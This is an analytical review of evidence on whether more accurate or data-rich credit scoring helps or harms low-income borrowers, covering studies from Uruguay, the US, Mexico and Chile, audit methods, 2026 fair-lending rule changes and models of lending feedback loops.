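*Data for Inclusion* (Vallarino, 2025) simulates how positive data would affect households in Uruguay. It uses the country's 2021 household survey, which covers income, work, education and debts. Vallarino gives each household an invented score for how much of its good financial behaviour lenders can see, then compares three data regimes. In the first, lenders see only missed payments. In the second, they use Score+, a score from the credit bureau Equifax that adds positive data. In the third, a hypothetical "open finance" system, lenders see full data on everyone.

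A household qualifies for a better score under Score+ if it has repaid regularly for 12 months, uses less than 30% of its available credit and has several financial products. Vallarino cuts the interest rate of qualifying households by 15% to 30%. The formulas are

r = r̄(1 − γψ)

burden = r × D / y

Here r̄ is the market interest rate, ψ is the household's visibility to lenders, γ is how strongly lenders respond to it, D is debt and y is income. For example, a household that earns 100,000 pesos a year and owes 20,000 at 60% has an interest burden of 12% of its income. Cutting the rate by 20%, to 48%, lowers the burden to 9.6%.

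| | Missed payments only | Score+ | Open finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average interest rate | 58.7% | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| Average interest burden, as a share of income | 11.8% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| Gini coefficient of interest burden | 0.319 | 0.276 | 0.251 |

Scores rose most for households in the third to sixth income deciles (tenths of the population, starting with the poorest). They barely changed for the bottom two deciles and rose only slightly for the top four.

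That pattern is plausible, but the model's assumptions may have produced it. To qualify, a household must already use formal credit. The model also restricts who can borrow, using an index that rises with employment, formal work, education and living in a town. Poor households are less likely to pass that test, whatever data lenders have.

The size of the benefit is also an assumption. Vallarino says the figures for the rate cuts come from providers' data after Score+ was introduced, but the simulation doesn't observe what any household paid. Only 35.4% of households got a better score, so cuts of 15% to 30% for them would lower the average rate by roughly 5% to 11%. The paper reports a fall of 18%, so its average may cover a different set of households. It also gives two starting poverty rates, 9.2% and 16.1%, though both fall by 0.8 percentage points under Score+.

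Vallarino's account of inequality is also inconsistent. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same burden, falls under Score+. Vallarino describes this as less regressive in the results section, but states elsewhere that Score+ makes the burden more regressive.

Both could be true, because the Gini coefficient doesn't depend on which households are poor. Suppose interest takes 12% of a poor household's income, 16% of a middle-income household's and 4% of a rich one's. If the middle household's burden falls to 12%, the Gini coefficient drops from 0.25 to 0.19. But the poor household is worse off relative to the others, because it still pays 12% while the average burden falls from 10.7% to 9.3%. The simulation also assigns a burden of zero to households without access to credit, so it treats them the same as households that borrow without paying interest.

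Vallarino suggests that scoring systems optimised only for accuracy may give disproportionately large benefits to middle- and upper-income households. The simulation can't test this, because it includes no defaults and no model trained to predict them. Its results fit the claim for middle-income households but not for upper-income households, which gained little.

### Bank accounts in the United States

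Zhao and Cochran tested real scoring models for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, using linked bank and credit bureau records for 424,546 people who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They defined default as falling 90 or more days behind, or a similarly serious event such as bankruptcy, within 12 months. They fitted logistic regression and XGBoost models with and without the bank data, then tested them on about a quarter of the records.

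The study classifies applicants as low- and moderate-income if their linked accounts received $51,000 or less over the previous year, rather than using the income of their neighbourhood. In the XGBoost model, bank data improved accuracy slightly more for these applicants, whose AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.849, than for higher-income applicants, whose AUC rose from 0.884 to 0.886.

Their approvals went the other way. The table shows approval rates at three cut-offs for the estimated chance of default.

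| Cut-off and model | Lower income: credit file only | Lower income: with bank data | Higher income: credit file only | Higher income: with bank data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, logistic regression | 40.3% | 38.5% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| 3%, XGBoost | 43.0% | 42.0% | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| 5%, logistic regression | 52.8% | 50.6% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| 5%, XGBoost | 53.8% | 53.3% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| 7%, logistic regression | 62.3% | 59.9% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
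| 7%, XGBoost | 61.4% | 61.4% | 84.9% | 85.5% |

Lower-income applicants lost more when a lender added bank data to a commercial credit score. With logistic regression, their approvals fell by 3.2 percentage points at the 3% cut-off and 4.2 points at the 7% cut-off, while approvals of higher-income applicants rose by 1.8 and 1.1 points.

A likely explanation is that credit files had made some low-income people look too safe. Among people with no serious delinquency on file, 1.95% of those with lower incomes defaulted, compared with 0.66% of the rest. Credit files leave out income, so a model that uses only them can't fully account for this difference. Bank data show how much money comes in and how much is left at the end of the month. This explanation fits Bakker and colleagues' finding that people from poor families default more often than others with the same score.

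The people who gained approvals probably included many higher-income borrowers with damaged credit records. At the 3% cut-off, bank data raised XGBoost's approval rate for people with recent serious delinquencies from 13.1% to 15.0%. In the sample, three-quarters of people with such delinquencies had higher incomes.

FinRegLab emphasises the benefits in its account of these results. It announced in a press release (FinRegLab, 2025) that machine learning and cash-flow data can expand access to credit without increasing lenders' default risk. For low- and moderate-income people, Zhao and Cochran highlight in their summary the large reduction in approvals of borrowers who later defaulted, but mention the fall in total approvals only in the detailed results.

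At the 3% cut-off, bank data lowered the logistic model's approval rate for lower-income applicants by 1.8 percentage points. About 97 of every 100 approvals lost, on balance, would have gone to people who didn't default in the first year. Bank data cut the share of this group's defaulters who were approved from 6.7% to 5.6%, but only about 5% of the group defaulted, so defaulters account for about 0.06 of the 1.8 points. Even if the group's default rate were twice as high, about 94 of every 100 lost approvals would have gone to people who didn't default.

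The model can be right about the people who lose approval even if most of them would have repaid, because a 3% cut-off for default risk excludes even applicants with a 95% chance of repaying. But the claim that better data protect poor borrowers from bad loans applies to only a small share of this group.

Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost had a different effect. With credit files alone, it raised approvals of lower-income applicants by 2.7 points at the 3% cut-off and 1.0 point at 5%, but lowered them by 0.9 points at 7%. A lender that made both changes would approve more people overall, and most of the additional approvals would go to higher-income applicants.

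| Change in approvals from XGBoost and bank data together, in percentage points | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| 3% cut-off | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| 5% cut-off | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| 7% cut-off | −1.0 | +0.9 |

In proportion to existing approvals, the gains at the strictest cut-off were similar, at 4.3% for lower-income applicants and 4.7% for the rest.

The way the study measured income may exaggerate the shift towards richer people. The researchers sorted applicants by the same deposits that the models used to predict default. Someone who linked only one of several accounts would look poor in both the researchers' sorting and the models' data. An independent measure of income, such as tax records, might show a smaller difference.

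The sample also leaves out many of the people bank data could help most. Everyone in it had opened a new credit account, and only 13% had lower incomes. The researchers excluded anyone without a credit score and had too few people with thin files to report results for them separately. They believe bank data would have performed better with more such people in the sample, but they couldn't test this.

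### App and phone records in Mexico

*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) studies applicants whom the US research leaves out. RappiCard Mexico, a joint venture between a bank and the delivery app Rappi, offers credit cards through the app. Between November 2020 and November 2022, 686,277 people in the sample applied without a credit bureau score because they had little or no credit history. Using simple rules, RappiCard approved about 20% of them.

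The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 123,042 of the approved cardholders to predict who would fall more than 60 days behind. Its AUC was 0.752 on cardholders not used in training, even though none of them had a conventional credit score. The AUC for people without a credit history was 0.674 in an Indian study that Chioda and colleagues cite.

To find out which data mattered, they removed each source in turn and fitted the model again.

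| Data removed | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Digital footprint, such as type of phone and email provider | 0.044 |
| Orders through the delivery app | 0.028 |
| Area-based bureau score and any limited credit history | 0.016 |
| Score based on mobile phone records | 0.009 |
| Social and economic facts about the neighbourhood | 0.001 |

The digital footprint can help lenders reach new borrowers because they can collect it from an application. But some of it may reflect wealth. Whether someone has an Apple phone is an important predictor of repayment, and people with expensive phones presumably tend to have higher incomes. If so, poorer applicants could again look riskier because of what they can't afford.

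Like credit files, app orders reveal less about people with short histories. When the researchers fitted separate models by number of orders, the AUC was 0.707 for people with two orders or fewer and 0.777 for those with at least 27. Lenders can therefore use orders to score new users, but less accurately than frequent customers.

It isn't clear how many more people would get a card. With a cut-off of 20%, the model would approve about 55% of the cardholders it was tested on, and 9.8% of those approved would default. But RappiCard had already approved all these people, so on this evidence the model would refuse almost half of its existing borrowers. It might also approve many applicants the old rules had refused, but nobody knows how they would have repaid. RappiCard planned to adopt the model and then lend to a random sample of people it rejected, which would help answer that question.

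The study reports no results by income. Its cardholders were 25 years old on average and lived in neighbourhoods where people aged 15 and over had an average of 12.4 years of schooling. In early 2023, only 24% of mobile phone users in Mexico had a delivery app installed. The study shows that lenders can predict repayment without a credit history, but not that they can do so for the poorest Mexicans.

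### When Chile deleted default records

If more data mainly helped better-off people, removing data might help the poor. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) studied a law that removed data in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*. In February 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone whose defaults totalled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. The law covered about 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but no longer saw unpaid debts to department stores and other non-bank lenders.

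A deletion like this makes people with clean records look riskier. Suppose 80 borrowers have no default on file and a 5% chance of defaulting, while 20 similar borrowers have a past default and a 25% chance. If the deletion means a lender can't tell them apart, its best estimate is 9% for everyone, so the 20 with a past default gain at the expense of the other 80.

Liberman and colleagues measured this effect with two sets of random forests, one with the deleted records and one without. Estimated risk rose for 61% of bank borrowers after the deletion. The researchers then compared these people's borrowing with that of people whose estimated risk had stayed the same. They used earlier groups of borrowers to check that borrowing in the two groups had previously followed similar trends.

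| | Change in estimated risk | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked safer after the deletion | −29% | +12% |
| People who looked riskier after the deletion | +22% | −6.4% |
| Both groups together | – | −3.5% |

The total fall was about $40 million over six months and was proportionally larger for lower-income borrowers. The people whose estimated risk rose most were poorer and borrowed smaller amounts. They closely resembled those who gained most, except that they had no default on file.

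People who took small loans also seem to have paid more. The median interest rate on small consumer loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from a base of 26%, and was close to 35% by the end of the following year. The first rise alone would add $53 a year to the interest on a $1,000 debt. Rates on large loans didn't change, so a general rise in interest rates is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers had no data on individual borrowers' rates, so they couldn't measure how much more any income group paid.

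They modelled the market and estimated that the deletion increased losses from adverse selection by 66%. These losses occur when lenders charge everyone a rate based on average risk, and some safe borrowers decide a loan isn't worth that rate. The estimate leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as protection for people who default after bad luck.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* quotes one of the researchers, Seth Zimmerman, as saying that restrictions on information often hurt "the kinds of people you intend to help". In Chile, though, the people the law targeted gained, as borrowing by people with past defaults rose by 46% relative to people without them. People in similar circumstances who had kept up with their payments were worse off. The gain may also have been brief, since the number of people with a reported default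 had almost returned to its old level within three years.

A US study, *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, found a similar transfer after credit bureaus in 2017 removed public records other than bankruptcies. A year later, people who had lost a public record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common.

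The Chilean result is good evidence that default records can benefit poorer borrowers as a group, even though they harm many individuals. However, the borrowing data cover only people who already dealt with banks. Department stores lend to more Chileans than banks do, and the researchers couldn't see what happened to store credit or to people with no formal credit.

### Who has records that lenders can use?

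Lenders can get new data about low-income people only if those people have the accounts, phones or purchases that produce it. In the US, most have a bank account. About 6.4% of adults had none in 2023, while 12.5% had no credit score in 2020, according to Kambara's corrected figures. Even if everyone without a bank account also lacks a score, about half of the people without scores have an account that a lender could examine. Zhao and Cochran estimate that bank data could make 18 to 40 million adults scorable, but they start from an older and much higher count of people without scores.

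Having a bank account doesn't always give a lender enough data. Zhao and Cochran dropped 31% of the people in their original data for lacking six months of records from a main current account. Someone who is paid in cash or moves between accounts may leave too few records for a lender to use.

Where the records do exist, their effect depends on how lenders treated the person before. If a lender refuses everyone without a credit score, new data can't reduce those people's chances of approval, and some will get a loan. People who already have a score can lose approval if their bank account shows a low income or frequent shortfalls.

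The first effect could easily outweigh the second. Suppose a lender has 100 low-income applicants, 20 of whom have no score and would normally be refused. If using bank data lowers the approval rate among the other 80 by 1.8 percentage points, as in the logistic model at the 3% cut-off, the lender makes about 1.4 fewer loans. Approving two of the 20 would more than make up for this. Low-income applicants would gain overall, but some people with clean credit files would lose access to credit.

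## What have studies and audits of lending models in use found by income?

The most detailed study of an automated lending system in use found that higher-income borrowers gained most. After a US government programme let software approve risky mortgages without a human review, lending rose by 14% among higher-income borrowers in the affected group and by 4% among lower-income ones. By contrast, a study of US ZIP codes found that online lenders raised approvals most in poorer areas, though at higher interest rates. Few other studies compare outcomes by income. Auditors usually compare racial groups, or men and women, because US law bans discrimination by race and sex but lets lenders refuse someone for having a low income.

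### When software could approve mortgages alone

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency, insures mortgages against default and sets rules for approving them. Until August 2016, it required a human underwriter to review every applicant with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. After that, automated underwriting software could approve these applicants directly. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) used the change to study what happens when lenders rely more on algorithms.

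Before the change, many loans to low-score borrowers were at a debt-to-income ratio of 43% and far fewer were at 44%, a pattern economists call bunching. Borrowers could avoid the human review by taking a slightly smaller loan. After the change, the bunching decreased, and the number of loans at most ratios above 43% more than doubled.

Some of that growth might have happened anyway. To estimate how much, the researchers used two groups that the policy didn't affect: borrowers with higher scores, and low-score borrowers with ratios of 35% or less. For each ratio above 35%, the number of low-score loans they would have expected without the policy comes from

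expected(low, after) = actual(low, before) + [actual(high, after) − actual(high, before)]

"Low" and "high" refer to credit scores. Each term is the number of loans at that ratio divided by the number of loans in the same group and period with ratios up to 35%.

Suppose that, for every 100 loans with ratios up to 35%, low-score borrowers took 30 loans above 43% before the change and 70 after it, while the figure for high-score borrowers rose from 60 to 65. If the low-score figure would also have risen by 5 without the policy, the policy added 35 loans above the limit. But some of these borrowers would otherwise have borrowed a little less and stayed under it. If there were 15 fewer loans between 35% and 43% than expected, 20 of the 35 were new loans and the other 15 were larger versions of loans that would have been made anyway.

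Using this method, Gao and colleagues found that the policy raised the number of loans to borrowers with scores below 620 by 10.3%. A further 8.6% of these borrowers moved from below the limit to above it. They repeated the calculation for August 2015, when no rule had changed, and found no effect.

About 14% of borrowers with low credit scores and debt-to-income ratios above 43% fell more than 90 days behind within two years. That rate did not rise significantly after the policy for borrowers with similar scores and debts, even in counties where unemployment grew most.

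But the FHA was now insuring more of these risky loans, so its overall delinquency rate rose from roughly 5.9% to 6.0%, a relative increase of about 1.6%. To cover this, it would have had to raise its annual insurance premium by about 0.018 percentage points, or $36 a year on a $200,000 mortgage, and safer borrowers would have paid part of the cost.

### Who got the extra mortgages

The table shows the effects for each group. The first column comes from the bunching method, and the other two come from a model of borrowers and lenders the researchers fitted to the same data. Consumer surplus is the value borrowers place on their loans beyond what they pay for them.

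| | Rise in number of loans | Rise in share eligible for loans above the limit | Rise in consumer surplus, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 13.6% | 141% | 14.8 |
| Lower income | 3.8% | 52% | 4.6 |
| White non-Hispanic | about 11% | 115% | 11.6 |
| Hispanic | about 11% | 92% | similar to White |
| Black | 1.4% (not significant) | 61% | 2.3 |

The researchers adjusted borrowers' incomes for typical incomes in each metropolitan area, then split the borrowers at the median. If the two halves were about the same size, nearly four-fifths of the extra loans went to the upper half. The gap between higher- and lower-income borrowers remained within each racial group, so it doesn't simply reflect race.

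The higher-income borrowers who gained had poor credit scores and often heavy debts. The result shows that the better-off among risky borrowers gained most, not that the policy mainly helped people at the top of the income distribution.

Lower-income people might have gained less because lenders still refused them or because fewer of them wanted larger loans. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues gave lower-income borrowers in their model the same preferences as the average borrower. About 62% of the shortfall remained, which suggests that approval rules explain most of the income gap. For Black borrowers, 32% remained. The researchers suggest that many Black borrowers lacked money for a down payment or didn't know about the change.

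The loans seem to have benefited borrowers. Low-score people who got a mortgage because of the policy moved to school districts rated one or two points higher on average, such as from a 5 to a 6 or 7. Interest rates on loans above the limit did not change. But the estimates of consumer surplus assume that borrowers understand their own risk. Those who underestimate their chance of default, or the cost of losing a home, gain less than estimated.

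This is good evidence that automation can favour higher-income borrowers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the FHA removed a compulsory human review rather than replacing a weaker default model with a better one. The stable delinquency rates suggest that the human reviews may have added little useful information. Lenders may also have worried less about the FHA challenging a loan that its own approved software had accepted. Lending to low-score borrowers rose by 16% at banks and 11% at other lenders, which the researchers expected to be less worried about regulators. Some of the extra lending therefore probably came from lower legal risk rather than better prediction.

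### Automation doesn't always mean more approvals

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found a different effect in a randomised comparison of human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. Humans did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. According to Gao and colleagues, the algorithm also approved fewer loans and charged higher rates. This presumably affected applicants with irregular incomes or damaged credit most, and many of them may have been poor, but the main results don't separate borrowers by income.

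Fixed rules in lending software can matter as much as its predictions. García and Garriga (2026), in *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, examined 30 million applications for US home-purchase mortgages. When lenders used software from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, the refusal rate jumped by 7.5 percentage points at a debt-to-income ratio of 50%. There was no such jump when lenders used software from its rival, Freddie Mac. The researchers estimate that Fannie Mae's threshold pushed 40,000 households into more expensive loans.

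Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a major underwriting system that had restricted some applicants because poor data made its risk estimates inaccurate. After the restriction was lifted, access to mortgages rose with no noticeable change in credit risk.

### Online lenders in poorer areas

The strongest evidence against a regressive effect in this part of the research comes from a study of US ZIP codes from 2010 to 2023, *Algorithmic credit allocation and the rise of financial inequality* (Touitou, 2025). It used difference-in-differences to compare changes in approval rates in places that fintech (online, technology-based) lenders entered with changes elsewhere. Entry raised approval rates by 6 to 9 percentage points, particularly in low-income and majority-minority areas.

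Interest rates also rose. As in Fuster and colleagues' mortgage simulation, some of the rise could come from newly approved borrowers paying high rates, rather than from anyone paying more for the same loan.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring model. A fintech lender brings an online application process, new sources of money and more competition, any of which could raise approvals. Companies choose where to expand, so the areas they entered might have changed anyway. A rise in approvals in a poor ZIP code could also go mainly to its better-off residents, which would be consistent with the FHA result.

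Algorithmic lenders may also base prices on something other than risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more for home-purchase mortgages than other borrowers with equivalent credit risk, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. Algorithmic lenders reduced the differences in rates by more than a third and showed no discrimination in refusing loans.

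One possible reason for the remaining gap is that lenders' algorithms set higher prices for people who are less likely to shop around. A better default model would not remove such a gap, because it comes from setting prices to increase profit. Lower-income borrowers might face the same mark-up, but the study compares borrowers by race, not income.

### What an audit measures

Auditors usually start with the approval ratio, the approval rate in a disadvantaged group divided by the rate in a comparison group. US employment cases often use an "80% rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and many lending audits have borrowed it.

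Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from lower-income people, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 from higher-income people, 95 of whom would repay. It approves 48 of the lower-income applicants and 80 of the higher-income applicants, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.60. If 44 of the 48 and 78 of the 80 would repay, the lender has approved 55% of the lower-income applicants who would repay and 82% of the higher-income ones. These are the true positive rates, and the gap between them is 27 percentage points. The gap is more informative than the ratio because it compares only people who would repay, but it is harder to measure because nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.

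The ratio of lower-income to higher-income applicants' approval rates depends on the cut-off as well as the model. In the FinRegLab study of bank-account data, the XGBoost model that used only credit files had a ratio of 0.59 at a 3% cut-off and 0.72 at a 7% cut-off. Both are below 0.8, so the model would fail the 80% rule if auditors applied it to income.

A statistical test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would normally produce. For two groups with approval rates p₁ and p₂, a standard test calculates

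z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants and p is the overall approval rate. A value above about 2 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If a lender approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, z is 1.4 with 100 applicants in each group and 6.4 with 2,000. The approval ratio is 0.8 in both cases. A significant result therefore shows that a gap is real, but not that it is large or unjustified. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2026), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, discuss formal tests for scoring models.

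Courts generally expect an auditor to compare similarly qualified applicants, according to Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*. This method works well for finding a loan officer who treats equally qualified people differently, but badly for auditing an algorithm. Coots and colleagues point out that if a model ignores race, an auditor who adjusts for everything the model uses will find no effect of race, even if the model's errors consistently hurt one group. The problem is more basic with income because income is often one of the inputs, so adjusting for the inputs removes the difference the auditor wants to measure.

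Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can also mislead. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most of its higher-income borrowers have a 3% chance and most of its lower-income borrowers have an 8% chance, the lower-income borrowers will default more often. The lender has held everyone to the same standard, but the difference in default rates might look like leniency towards lower-income borrowers.

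Coots and colleagues therefore compare profits across groups. If a lender prices risk accurately and wants the same return on every loan, it should earn about the same return from each group, whatever the group's default rate. An unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender overcharges that group for its risk. The test needs only repayment records, so auditors could apply it to income groups, but Coots and colleagues compare groups by race and gender. The test can't show how a refusal affected anyone, because it covers only funded loans.

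### An audit of a Southern European lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports the pattern that critics of accuracy-optimised scoring would expect. It uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within 12 months. Applicants were classified by surname and postcode, which placed 23% of them in the disadvantaged group.

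| Model | AUC | Approval ratio | Gap in true positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 16.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.783 | 0.61 | 19.3 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 20.5 |

The disadvantaged group's position got worse on both measures as accuracy rose, and fairness adjustments reversed much of this. But surname and postcode roughly indicate ethnicity and neighbourhood rather than income, and the study's figures are inconsistent with each other.

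The study reports that the logistic model approved 11.4% of the disadvantaged group and 17.1% of other applicants, but also that it approved 53% and 69%, respectively, of those who would repay. If about 85% of applicants repaid, the model must have approved at least 45% of all applicants. The reported "approval rates" look more like the shares predicted to default. In that case, the model predicted default less often for the disadvantaged group than for others, and the main finding might be reversed.

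The accuracy figures are also odd. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted chances of default, so lower is better. The logistic model scored 0.162 and the neural network 0.149, both worse than the 0.129 that would come from giving every applicant the same 15.2% chance. According to the study, the models did not use group membership, but the reported logistic regression includes a coefficient for it. Until someone explains these contradictions, the results are too unreliable to support a claim about accuracy and inequality.

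### Why auditors rarely compare rich and poor

The main US law on fair lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and against people because their income comes from public assistance. It does not ban discrimination by level of income. A lender may not reject an applicant because her $1,500 a month comes from benefits rather than wages, but it may reject any applicant for whom $1,500 a month is too little to cover the payments.

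Income is also a legitimate predictor of default. A lender accused of favouring one race has to justify the difference, and Coots and colleagues note that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason. A lender that approves fewer low-income people can usually cite creditworthiness.

Lenders frequently ask for applicants' incomes, so a lack of data is not the main obstacle to auditing lending models by income. Such an audit could be easier and more accurate than one by race. Outside mortgages, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex. Kumar and colleagues explain that lenders are allowed to collect this information to test themselves but rarely do, perhaps because they fear it would help people sue them. Auditors therefore often have to guess race from surnames and addresses. US mortgage lenders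 report applicants' incomes to the government, which is how Gao and colleagues could compare income groups.

Regulators can ask for more than the law requires. In 2017 the CFPB told Upstart, an online lender whose model used data on education, that it did not intend to take enforcement action over the model. In return, Upstart had to report how it was expanding credit to traditionally underserved people. According to Kumar and colleagues, advocacy groups complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate Upstart's fairness analysis.

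The legal doctrine of disparate impact has given low-income applicants some indirect protection. Under it, a policy can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender never intended that. The lender can defend the policy as a business necessity, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Where poverty and race overlap, a lender that changed its model to avoid such a claim might also approve more poor applicants. But the effect on traditional scoring was limited. As of 2022, Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate-impact challenge to credit scores.

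### The rules in December 2026

US federal regulators have abandoned disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, removes the "effects test" that had been part of Regulation B since 1977 and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, an analysis by the US law firm Husch Blackwell, notes that the bureau had never taken this position before and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

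The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its inspections and enforcement before it changed Regulation B, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The main regulator of national banks also removed it from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under that act.

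Courts may not agree with the CFPB. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the consumer organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. In early December, the rule appeared to still be in force and both cases undecided.

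States can set their own disparate-impact rules, so a lender could face claims over the same model in one state but not in another. Lenders are contesting these state rules as well. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's argument that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids.

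The European Union regulates the model itself more closely. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* lists the resulting duties, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, transparency, accuracy and human oversight. These duties could make it easier to see how a model treats poorer applicants, but the list includes no minimum approval ratio for income or any other trait.

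## Can a gap in access grow from one round of lending to the next?

In theory, a gap in access can grow from one round of lending to the next. When a lender refuses someone, it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. The applicant loses a chance to build a credit record and may apply to other lenders, which changes those lenders' pool of applicants. Any of these effects can make the next refusal more likely. But the support comes mostly from theory and simulation, and the simulations either compare racial groups or don't compare groups. Data on real borrowers show that gaps in credit scores last for years, but not that more accurate scoring makes them grow.

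### What a lender never learns

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 20% estimated chance of default. Its model gives 100 similar applicants a 25% chance, but the true figure is 10%. The lender refuses them all, so next year's data contain nothing to correct the mistake. If the model had put the chance at 10% when it was really 25%, the lender would have approved them all, seen about 25 defaults and raised its estimate.

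Mistakes that make people look too risky can therefore last longer than those that make them look too safe. This matters most for groups with imprecise scores, such as people with thin files. Even if the first model's errors for such a group average zero, the group could look too risky after a few rounds, because the lender has corrected only the errors that favoured the group.

The problem is smaller when a refused applicant borrows elsewhere, because the lender can then look up how they repaid, as Blattner and Nelson did. It is worst for people every lender refuses.

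*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates a bank that learns only from its own customers. The simulation used records of credit card customers in Taiwan and of borrowers on two online lending platforms, one Chinese and one American. The bank trained its first model on a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 people. In each later round, it accepted the new applicants the model predicted would repay, then retrained the model on the larger pool. The paper compares this bank with one that saw everyone's outcome.

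The first bank's accuracy fell slightly in nearly every version, while its true positive rate rose. Scarone and Baeza-Yates conclude that an outside observer could think the system was improving when it was getting worse. However, the true positive rate rose largely because the bank's records don't include newly refused applicants, so any new wrongful refusals aren't counted.

The simulation may also contain a serious error. In the Taiwanese data, 22% of people defaulted. One model had an accuracy of 81% but a true positive rate of only 35%, so a "positive" prediction must have meant default. If it had meant repayment, the model would have been wrong about at least half of all customers. The simulated bank kept the people with positive predictions, so unless the researchers reversed the labels first, it was lending to the people the model predicted would default. The study also doesn't compare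 groups, so it is weak evidence about gaps in access.

### How a loan changes the next score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what one round of lending does to a group's credit scores. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change is

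Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan raises the person's score on average if ρ is above two-thirds. A refusal leaves it unchanged. The change in the whole group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people the lender approves and Δ(x) is their expected change.

For example, suppose a group of 100 people has 20 members at each of five probabilities of repayment: 95%, 85%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The lender earns $100 on each repaid loan, loses $400 on each default and approves the safest people first.

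| Share of group approved | Chance of repaying among the last 20 approved | Change in group's average score | Lender's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | +12.75 | $1,500 |
| 40% | 85% | +21.00 | $2,000 |
| 60% | 75% | +24.75 | $1,500 |
| 80% | 50% | +17.25 | −$1,500 |
| 100% | 25% | −1.50 | −$7,000 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of average score change against approval rate the outcome curve. It rises while the lender adds people whose scores will probably rise, then falls once defaults among the people added lower scores by more than repayments raise them. In the example, the lender profits most by approving 40% of the group, but the group's average score would rise most at 60%. Lending to the 20 people with a 75% chance of repaying would raise their scores on average but reduce the lender's profit.

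A lender that maximises profit won't lower the group's average score if it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Here the lender needs 80% and the borrower 67%. A lender that can recover most of its money by selling the borrower's car may not meet that condition.

The gap between groups can still grow. Suppose a richer group has 80 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 20 with an 85% chance. The lender approves them all, and their average score rises by 59 points, compared with 21 for the poorer group. The gap widens by 38 points even though both groups gain and the lender judges everyone's risk correctly. Approving 60% of the poorer group would reduce this widening by less than 4 points, so most of it comes from the difference in repayment chances rather than refusals. In practice, scores have a maximum, which limits how much the scores of people near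 the top can rise.

A rule that forces the lender to approve equal shares of both groups could help or harm the poorer one. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable choice under the rule is to approve 60% of each, which is also the best rate for the poorer group's scores. If the richer group is 20 times as large, refusing any of its members costs the lender more than making bad loans to the poorer group, so the lender approves everyone and the poorer group's average score falls.

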